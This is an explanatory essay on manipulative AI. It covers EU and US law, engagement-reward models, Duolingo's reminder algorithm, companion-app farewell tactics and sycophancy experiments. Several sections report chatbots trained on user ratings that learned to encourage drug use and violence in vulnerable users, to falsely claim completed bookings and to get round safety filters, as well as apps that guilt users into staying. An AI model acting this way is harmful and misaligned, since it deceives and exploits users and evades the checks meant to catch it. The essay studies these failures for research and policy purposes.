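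The picture of a crying fox sent to reproach an adult for missing her Spanish lesson would probably escape both bans. It may well be manipulative in the Commission's sense, but opening the app is a small change in behaviour and usually leads to ten minutes of Spanish practice. A ban could apply if the picture were part of a system of streaks and rewards that caused a child serious anxiety or lost sleep. The Act covers AI systems, so it might not apply to a drawing that staff select after an A/B test and send to everyone. An algorithm that learns which reproach works best on each learner is much more likely to count as an AI system.

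Other EU laws have lower thresholds. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, but it protects the decisions people make as consumers, so it would apply more easily to a misleading message about renewing a subscription than to a sad cartoon about practice. The Digital Services Act bans dark patterns only on online platforms, which may not include many chatbots and learning apps.

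### Reading pupils' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, whether or not anyone uses the results to influence them. Authorities do not have to show harm. *Recital 44* gives two main reasons for the ban. The systems are unreliable because emotional expression varies so much between cultures, between situations and even within one person, and pupils and employees are in a weak position to object. *Teaching without emotions* reports that some commentators think lawmakers relied too much on the argument that the science is weak. If the systems became accurate, that argument would no longer apply, but pupils would still have little power to refuse.

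The Commission lists inferring pupils' interest and attention among the prohibited uses, which would cover a school that scores attention with webcams and software. A school may still track where pupils look during an online exam to catch cheating, because gaze alone is not an emotion. The ban applies once the software turns gaze into a score for interest or anxiety. The Commission reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* observes that the ban itself mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also mentions intentions. This difference gives some support to a supplier who argues that attention isn't an emotion.

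The Commission limits the ban on emotion recognition to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. A tutoring chatbot may infer from a pupil's words that he is frustrated, but not from his typing rhythm. The ban also depends on the setting, so a college can't require its students to use a language app that reads emotions from their voices, though an adult can choose to use the same app herself.

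The law makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission accepts systems that help pupils with autism, for example, but it limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. Schools cannot use the medical exception to monitor general wellbeing or motivation, or to screen pupils for depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft would not qualify.

### Therapy under the AI Act

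*Recital 29* protects lawful psychological treatment from the bans on manipulation and exploitation if it follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. The Commission would allow even subliminal techniques on those terms. It also says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. That example does not mention consent. Most mental health apps have no clinical validation, and according to *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion EU AI Act*, companies could exploit such allowances by stretching the meaning of "therapeutic purposes" or adding therapeutic claims to their terms of service.

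A therapy chatbot trained to lengthen sessions might bring up a new worry whenever a user is about to leave. The allowance for treatment would not protect it unless there was a sound clinical reason to keep her talking. Even without such a reason, the chatbot would be legal under Article 5 unless it materially distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Twenty extra minutes in one session would not meet that test, but months of growing dependence might, especially if she put off seeing a human therapist as a result.

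If the ban does not apply, few other parts of the Act do. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses, though one that reads emotions from biometric data would. The rules for those uses begin in December 2027. A chatbot intended to treat a disease can also be high-risk as a medical device, but the obligations for such products begin in August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*.

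Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, separate Commission guidelines suggest repeating the reminder for users who are distressed or at risk of becoming attached. Users who know they are talking to software can still be unaware that it learned to prolong their sessions.

### Enforcement in the EU

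About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It gives August 2025 as the date they became enforceable, while the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules. In May 2026, the Commission reported that member states were still designating the authorities responsible. On either date, the bans had applied for at least six months before authorities could enforce them.

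Lawmakers have since extended Article 5. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, bans took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers did not add a ban on addictive design, which several respondents to a consultation had raised. The Commission thinks Article 5 already covers the most harmful cases and has promised to monitor the rest.

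The Commission also saw little need for stricter rules on AI systems for independent learning, citing limited evidence of harm and no known incidents. This is weak reassurance because the main incident database it consulted draws mostly on media coverage, and journalists rarely report harms such as a child feeling guilty about missing a lesson.

### Rules in the United States

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

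An app that falsely tells a learner that her classmates have overtaken her might therefore be deceptive, if the claim affects what she buys or uses. The crying fox makes no claim, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that it was unfair. That would be difficult because, under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact is not ordinarily enough. An attention monitor for classrooms would raise a problem under Section 5 mainly if its maker exaggerated its accuracy.

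The FTC has used Section 5 against dark patterns that cost people money. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million, partly over confusing buttons that led players to make unwanted purchases. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable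 rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this provision, so the final law does not forbid these methods.

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Because the law restricts who may provide therapy, a therapy chatbot would break it whether or not it prolonged sessions. Illinois also forbids therapists to use AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, whereas the EU's restriction on emotion recognition makes an exception for therapy.

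### Harm and process

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of how it works on a person, regardless of its results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly distinguish "process harm", the damage to a person's reasoning, from "outcome harm", the bad results. They describe the AI Act as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This is broadly right for the first two bans, although Article 5(1)(a) requires a manipulative technique as well as harm. The ban on reading pupils' emotions requires neither.

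In practice, too, the two kinds of harm can occur separately. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A regulator who found many manipulative lines in a chatbot's replies would still need separate evidence of their effects.

The fox's tears, the farewell line and the flattery of the poet are each manipulative on at least one philosophical account, but all three are probably legal under Article 5 when the users are adults. The difference between the philosophical accounts and the law is clearest for the chatbot that secretly helps people stop smoking. Susser and colleagues could call it manipulation and still think the benefit justified it, while the Commission sees no need to ban it because the result is good.

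Without a harm threshold, a ban that used a definition as broad as Klenk's could cover much ordinary advertising and many cheerful reminders. But a threshold works badly for small losses spread over many people. If a farewell line takes ten minutes a night from two million users, they lose more than 300,000 hours a night in total, though hardly any of them could show a significant injury. The Commission does count the number of people affected when it judges significance, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be material. The FTC is more flexible, since its 1980 statement accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. However, the FTC was mainly concerned with financial harm, and it is harder to put a monetary value on lost evenings.

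## Why training for engagement or approval can produce manipulation

In the companion app example, training for longer conversations produced a farewell line that nobody wrote. The reward in such training is a number that depends on how users respond, such as minutes of use or thumbs-up ratings. A system can raise this number by serving users better as they are, or by changing them so that they respond more. For example, a tutoring program can get a thumbs-up by explaining fractions clearly, or by convincing a pupil that he has understood fractions when he hasn't. Training reinforces both behaviours because they receive the same rating.

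The change in the user need not be bad. A pupil who comes to enjoy algebra, for example, also returns more often. But training selects methods by how much reward they produce, and a method that bypasses a user's reasoning may produce more reward than one that gives her reasons, or training may find it first.

### A reward that depends on the user's state of mind

Developers usually model this kind of training as if users' preferences never changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In a simplified version of its model, which omits the state of the outside world, the user has a state of mind m at each step. This includes everything that affects how she judges the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, and the reward r(a, m) depends on both the action and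 her state of mind, so the same reply can please her in March and annoy her in June. The action also affects her state of mind at the next step.

A recommender system that learns from clicks as they arrive in effect maximises

r(a₁, m₁) + r(a₂, m₂) + r(a₃, m₃) + …

The system's first action helps determine the user's second state of mind, so the system can get more reward overall by accepting less now to make the user easier to please later.

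In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one gives a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gives a reward of 100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that maximises reward over three or more steps does best by converting him, even though Bob as he was at the start would never have wanted this.

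A simple inequality gives the general condition. Suppose a user brings in r₀ a day as she is and r₁ a day once the system has changed her, and that changing her costs c in lost reward. Over n days, the change pays if

n(r₁ − r₀) > c.

If a companion app loses two hours of conversation while making a man more dependent on it, and he then talks to it for 35 minutes a day instead of 30, the app makes up the lost time in 24 days. Over a long enough period, even a tiny daily gain will exceed the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for users who have two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first.

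The system doesn't have to plan any of this. If a company runs an A/B test for a month and keeps the version that people use more, it will select whatever influence increases use within that month.

Rewarding only immediate responses sometimes helps, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes ten days to work if training counts only the first hour. But it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the site less next week, so a system trained only on today's clicks will promote it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. They conclude that no choice of period reliably removes the incentive to influence users.

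### Whose judgement should count

A developer could instead score every action by the user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing directly by changing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained this way. The developer fits a model of what a user named Charlie approves of now, then trains the chatbot to score well on that model over long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might learn to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

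Scoring by the user's final preferences has the opposite fault. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. The paper compares this to standard training on human ratings, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected them.

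The mathematics alone can't determine which version of a person has authority. If the numbers stay the same but the conspiracy theories are replaced with exercises that a patient dreads at first and values later, Bob's conversion can look like a desirable recovery.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows influence only if users would judge the result at least as good as having no system, whatever state of mind they could end up in. Treating the woman who is afraid of telephone calls would probably pass this test, since she wants to be able to ring a shop both before and after treatment, but Bob's conversion fails it. If a person's judgements would differ greatly between states of mind, the rule may prevent the system from acting at all. A developer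 would also have to know how people would judge the system in states of mind they have not yet reached, which clicks and ratings don't reveal.

### How Duolingo chooses its reminders

Duolingo's practice reminders are a well-documented case of an engagement reward in a learning app. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the algorithm behind them. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among the same options and learns from the results which ones work best. In a post for its users, Duolingo (2020) compared this to trying a room full of slot machines and gradually favouring the ones that pay out most.

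The algorithm chooses among message templates that staff have written and tried on a small number of learners. Each time a reminder is due, it first rules out the templates that do not apply. Some make sense only for a learner who has bet on her streak, the number of days in a row she has completed a lesson. Others can be sent only on Mondays. The word "sleeping" in the paper's title refers to templates that are temporarily unavailable.

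The algorithm then estimates how well each remaining template works. The reward is a completed lesson, and Duolingo's published data record whether the learner completed one within two hours of the reminder. The algorithm compares each template with others sent to the same type of learner, because people with long streaks tend to practise whatever message they get. If 50% of learners with long streaks do a lesson after a certain reminder, and 50% of similar learners do one after other reminders, that template has no effect of its own. A template that gets 6% of lapsed learners to practise does have an effect if the alternatives get 5%.

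The company based these estimates on about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. It found that the best template varied with the language people were studying. "Time for [language]" worked very well for learners of Chinese but was usually not the best choice for learners of English.

The next step deals with novelty. A message that a learner has never seen is more persuasive than one she saw yesterday, so an algorithm that kept sending the best template would wear it out. Duolingo's version subtracts a penalty from the score of any template the learner has seen recently, and the penalty shrinks as days pass:

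adjusted score = estimated effect − penalty × 2^(−d/h)

Here d is the number of days since she last saw the template, and h is the number of days it takes for half the penalty to disappear. If h were ten days, half the penalty would remain after ten days and a quarter after twenty. The word "recovering" in the title refers to this fading of the penalty, and Duolingo uses the same curve to model how people forget words.

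Finally, the algorithm picks a template at random, favouring those with higher adjusted scores. Picking at random keeps some data coming in on the weaker templates, in case their estimates are wrong. In a live test, Yancey and Settles found that the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Duolingo had 64.9 million daily active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), and 0.5% of that is about 325,000 people.

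### What the reminder reward leaves out

The reward records that someone completed a lesson, but not what they learned or why they came back. Duolingo writes in its own post that most people have probably swiped away a reminder and felt a bit guilty. A reproachful template that brings in more lessons scores higher regardless of how learners felt, and an A/B test that counts only openings has the same limitation. If a learner does one lesson under pressure and deletes the app days later, a two-hour window also misses the deletion.

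The algorithm's ability to influence people is limited, however. It can't write messages, and according to the 2020 post, it learns which templates suit types of learner, not what each person fears. It is poorly suited to changing someone's preferences over a long period. Staff who design features and compare them over weeks have more scope to do that.

Timing now gets much of the attention. In an interview excerpted by Lenny Distilled, Jackson Shuttleworth, who manages Duolingo's retention team, said the company sends learners two reminders a day about their streaks. The first arrives 23 and a half hours after the previous day's practice. He said people mostly welcome the reminders because they care about their streaks. He also recommended giving learners flexibility when they begin a streak and less once it is long. This makes commercial sense, because someone with a 300-day streak will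 put up with stricter rules, but it also means the pressure grows as she becomes more attached to her streak. Deconstructor of Fun's *Push Notifications*, an outside analysis, reproduces a reminder that a 36-day streak will end in ten minutes, and another in which a character complains that his apprentice is ignoring him again.

Optimising for engagement can also mean bothering people less. Hansen (2025), who led the engineers on Duolingo's notifications team until November 2025, describes more than 100 experiments. In one, the team stopped sending certain messages to learners who had already practised that day, which cut more than 11 million notifications a day and added a record number of daily active users for a single experiment. Another kept non-urgent messages at least 30 minutes apart, and use rose again. Hansen does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that people mute an app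 that pesters them. A measure of daily use can pick up the effect of muting, but a two-hour measure can't. Hansen also doesn't say whether the 2020 algorithm still chooses the wording.

Duolingo as a whole still aims to increase use. Its annual report for 2025 describes running thousands of A/B tests "to optimize each feature for maximum engagement". The Next Web (2026) reports that the company is pursuing a goal of 100 million daily active users by 2028, even where this reduces short-term revenue. 24/7 Wall St. reports that in late 2026 a company-wide bonus depended on growth in daily active users.

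*Lessons From The Green Owl* (2026), an essay by a Duolingo employee, reports that teams also track how fast learners progress through a course and how often they answer correctly, and that they "almost never launch a change that boosts engagement but hurts learning". If so, these measures limit the changes teams make to raise engagement, although the reminder algorithm's own reward does not include learning. The essay also reports that when Duolingo replaced a system that penalised mistakes with one that limits use through a draining battery, active users and subscription sales rose but total time spent learning fell. The company had decided beforehand to accept some losses, and teams spent the following months trying to reverse them.

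### Why it can pay to target a few users

A chatbot that writes its own replies has many more options than one that chooses from a list of templates. If it knows something about each user, it can also behave differently with different people.

In an invented example, 100 people tell a chatbot about something harmful they want to do, and it can either give honest advice or validate the wish. Ninety-eight of them have an 80% chance of approving of honest advice and a 30% chance of approving of validation. For the other two, the chances are 20% and 90% respectively.

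| What the chatbot does | Approval among the 98 | Approval among the two | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives honest advice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Always validates | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Validates only the two | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

If only the first two policies were available, training would favour honesty by a wide margin. Once the chatbot can tell the users apart, the highest-scoring policy is to be honest with 98 of them and encourage the other two to harm themselves or someone else.

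The company would see approval rise from 78.8% to 80.2%, which looks like an ordinary improvement. With about 13,000 ratings for each version, an A/B test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and the company would ship the version that targets two in every 100 users. An employee who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none from the users that version harms.

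Targeting requires the chatbot to recognise vulnerable users fairly accurately. Wrongly validating an ordinary user lowers expected approval by 0.5, while validating a vulnerable user raises it by 0.7. Even if the chatbot recognises both vulnerable users, targeting raises average approval only if it misjudges fewer than about 2.9% of the others. Personalisation makes vulnerable users easier to recognise by supplying more information about each person, whether or not the company collected it for that purpose.

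### Training a model on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such a policy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test situations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Another copy of Llama played these users in most settings. The researchers then trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model.

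In the therapy setting, each simulated user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, in a single exchange with the chatbot. At first, all the users who expressed a strong wish to do something harmful rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. Within a few rounds the chatbot began to encourage drug use, theft and violence, and it became more extreme as training went on. It sometimes advised users on how to carry out the act.

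The model learned different methods in other settings. In one, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. It learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who tried it a good experience. The model learned to leave out the risks. When users asked political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

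Not all real users would reward a therapist for such encouragement, so the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Most were independent people who rewarded good advice. A minority were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and rewarded validation. Their background descriptions hinted at these traits. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After training, the researchers gave it two requests that differed only in how the user's character was described, and it answered one responsibly and the other harmfully. The result also held when the descriptions did not identify these users as gullible.

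The researchers then let a model trained with 10% vulnerable users write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while stating that it would manipulate or deceive her. Reasoning about how a reply will influence someone would count as evidence of intent under the definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating it as evidence because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its replies. They suggest that training distorted the reasoning to support whatever had earned a reward.

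### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tested two obvious ways to try to prevent this. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

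The standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were a weak safeguard, because training on exploitable ratings often didn't change the scores. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general test is unlikely to include the particular cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The second method used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

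In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline conversations to encourage harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, the model trained with filtering stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them. A user who is falsely told that her flight is booked will find out at the airport, but she may never realise that the chatbot raised doubts about the weather in New York because it couldn't book the flight.

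This is a particular problem for therapy and tutoring products. "You deserve a rest" can be sound advice for an exhausted student, but it can also excuse avoidance in someone who has missed a month of classes. A judge that sees only one exchange may not be able to distinguish the two cases, and the filter leaves in the ambiguous replies.

### How far the simulation carries over to real users

The most serious objection to these experiments is that no real person took part. The researchers decided that some users would reward harmful validation, so the results can't show how many such people exist or how they rate replies. A language model playing a user may also have quirks that make it easier for another model to exploit than a person would be. And the simulated users' descriptions gave fairly clear clues to their character, whereas real users may reveal theirs slowly and inconsistently,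 which would make it harder to keep mistakes below a threshold like the 2.9% in the example above.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority to give such ratings, and that training on real users would have been costly and ethically doubtful. The first point is a good answer on how common the ratings must be, but it leaves doubt about whether a model could recognise the minority. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers were correct. Paid evaluators are arguably harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But the stakes in that study were much lower than in therapy, and it did not test targeting.

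Similar training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. The training method was crude, and the researchers expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they rewarded the model over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the model was not much more harmful than when they rewarded it over one or two. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that training for immediate approval can produce manipulation than that a system will learn to cultivate a user's dependence over weeks.

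In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is evidence from a deployed product for the basic incentive argument. It does not support the finding that a chatbot will single out the 2% of users who reward it for doing harm, because this model flattered people in general.

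## Experiments on single conversations

Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users, so their training experiments could not show how real people respond to a manipulative reply. Other researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot, having them talk to it for a few minutes, and measuring what they do or believe afterwards. The chatbots resembled companion apps or general-purpose assistants. None was a learning app or delivered a course of therapy.

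### Goodbyes on companion apps

Lines much like the farewell in the earlier example, "before you go, one more thing", appear on real companion apps. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas explains that they chose this moment because it clearly shows that a user wants to leave. In a preliminary study of people using three companion apps, nearly a quarter said goodbye before they left, and they were more likely to do so after longer conversations.

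The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot and then sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, starting a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the chatbot could not draw on earlier chats. Two of the researchers read every reply and marked those they considered emotionally manipulative.

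They found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellness, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. The paper's abstract originally gave 43%, but a later version gives 37%, in line with the detailed results. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says the rate was much higher than anyone on the team had expected.

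About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. About 16% used a curiosity hook, which hints at something the user will miss by leaving. In 13%, the chatbot described holding the user back or refused permission to go. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

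These figures describe what the apps sent to GPT-4o after a very short conversation, and real users may get different replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from popular characters. Some of these characters may have been written as jealous or domineering, in which case a line about grabbing the user's arm would be part of the fiction. The two raters agreed almost perfectly, but both were on the research team and knew what it was looking for.

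The audit also can't show where the lines came from. A company might have trained its model on engagement, instructed it to keep people talking, or used a model that had learned clingy goodbyes from fiction. Flourish shows that a chatbot can let people go without such lines. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its business aims.

### What keeps people talking after goodbye

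To find out whether such replies work, the researchers paid 1,161 adults $3 each to talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion-style chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. One was a friendly, neutral goodbye, and the others came from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

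The table gives the average time and number of messages after Jessie's reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds | Messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
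| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, and the curiosity hook was the most effective by a wide margin. It drew more messages partly because people had to write back to learn what the "one more thing" was. But asking "what is it?" accounts for only one message, and people sent 3.6 on average.

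The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then tested statistically whether those feelings accounted for the extra use. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hook. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt and enjoyment did not help to explain the extra use. The lack of guilt may be because people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

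This kind of analysis is weaker than the comparison of the replies themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but could not assign the feelings. Participants also rated their feelings after the conversation had ended, so those who stayed may have inferred that they had been curious. A further experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer support. On a 100-point scale, people who got the hook after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 68, compared with 52 for those who got a neutral goodbye. The two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, at 57 and 58, so the hook made people stay without making the conversation seem more pleasant.

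That experiment also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The hook worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it does not need much of a relationship. But some people use a companion app for months, and a plea such as "I need you" may well affect them more by then.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot or offering to talk later that evening. Others objected, and one told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol". Much of the extra use after the pleas and threats was therefore spent saying goodbye. Every participant in this sample who received the curiosity hook showed interest in what Jessie had to say.

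### Whether noticing the tactic protects people

The farewell experiments offer some evidence on whether people can discount an influence once they notice it, which bears on the dispute over whether manipulation must be hidden. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), which summarises the research, reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay out of curiosity. This supports Susser and colleagues' view that awareness gives people some protection. However, cruder replies, such as refusing to let the user leave, also kept people longer than a neutral goodbye, although almost anyone would notice them. Politeness and irritation can keep people in a conversation even when they recognise the manipulation.

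De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting the curiosity hook as manipulation. In the experiment with written exchanges, however, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hook had no detectable effect on whether they would quit the app, warn other people about it, hold the company liable or think the company deserved to be sued. Restraint and neglect made all four more likely.

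A company that A/B tested farewell lines for both use and complaints would therefore have good reason to drop the threats and keep the hook. In the audit, though, the hook appeared in only about 6% of replies on the five companion apps, while the less effective pleas were much more common. If the companies had been selecting farewell lines for engagement, one would expect the hook to be more common than the pleas. Chatbots imitating emotional dialogue from fiction would explain the pattern at least as well, although the researchers did not test this.

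The main weakness of the experiments is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to go on talking. Someone who has decided to go to bed has a stronger reason to leave, so the hook might delay them for less time. However, people who do online studies for pay usually want to finish quickly, and these participants did not know that they would get a bonus for extra minutes, which makes the 82 additional seconds more impressive.

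Each participant also saw only one farewell line, once. Duolingo found that a reminder works less well when a learner has seen it recently, and a promise of "one more thing" may also become less effective once users learn that the thing is never important. The people who rated the company had read a two-line exchange with a fictional app, and someone who had been persuaded to stay every night for a month might rate it more harshly. The experiments show that a single line can keep people in a conversation for another minute or two. They did not measure whether people slept less, trusted the app less or came to depend on it.

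### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy can also influence people who have no wish to leave. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot tells people that they behaved well in a quarrel. They focused on approval of the user's actions, which is harder to check than agreement with a factual claim. A chatbot can flatter a user even while contradicting her, for example by answering that she did what was right for her when she writes that she did something wrong.

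The researchers first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. The researchers also used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the act. Newer models may behave differently. Reddit readers can also misjudge a dispute, but the researchers got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers as the standard.

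Next, they ran three experiments to test how this approval affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, in all of which readers had sided against the person who posted. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had adjusted one version of this chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models do. The percentages below compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

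| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking the first step to improve things, or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, approval raised the feeling of being in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to repair by half a point. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The letters are closer to behaviour than a rating is, but the researchers did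 not plan this analysis in advance.

One likely explanation is that the approving replies less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view. A friend who hears someone complain about their sister might ask how the sister would tell the story. Without that question, it is easier to go on feeling wronged.

### Trust in an approving chatbot

People whom the chatbot approved of also rated its replies as 9% to 15% better in quality and were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Those who believed they were dealing with an AI reported 6% to 9% more trust in it. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would push it towards approval, for the reasons given in the previous section. Users would not complain, since many described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that compared human and AI labels, approval had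 a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

Two plausible safeguards made no difference to these judgements. A machine-like tone changed people's views of the dispute as much as a warm one did, so a company could not solve the problem by making its chatbot less friendly. Telling people that an AI had written the reply did not help either. They trusted the AI less than a supposed human adviser and rated the same words as worse, but the words changed their views just as much. This is a problem for laws that rely on telling users they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in Karpas that very few users are unaware of this anyway. A notice that the chatbot tends to side with whoever is talking to it would be more relevant, but the researchers did not test one.

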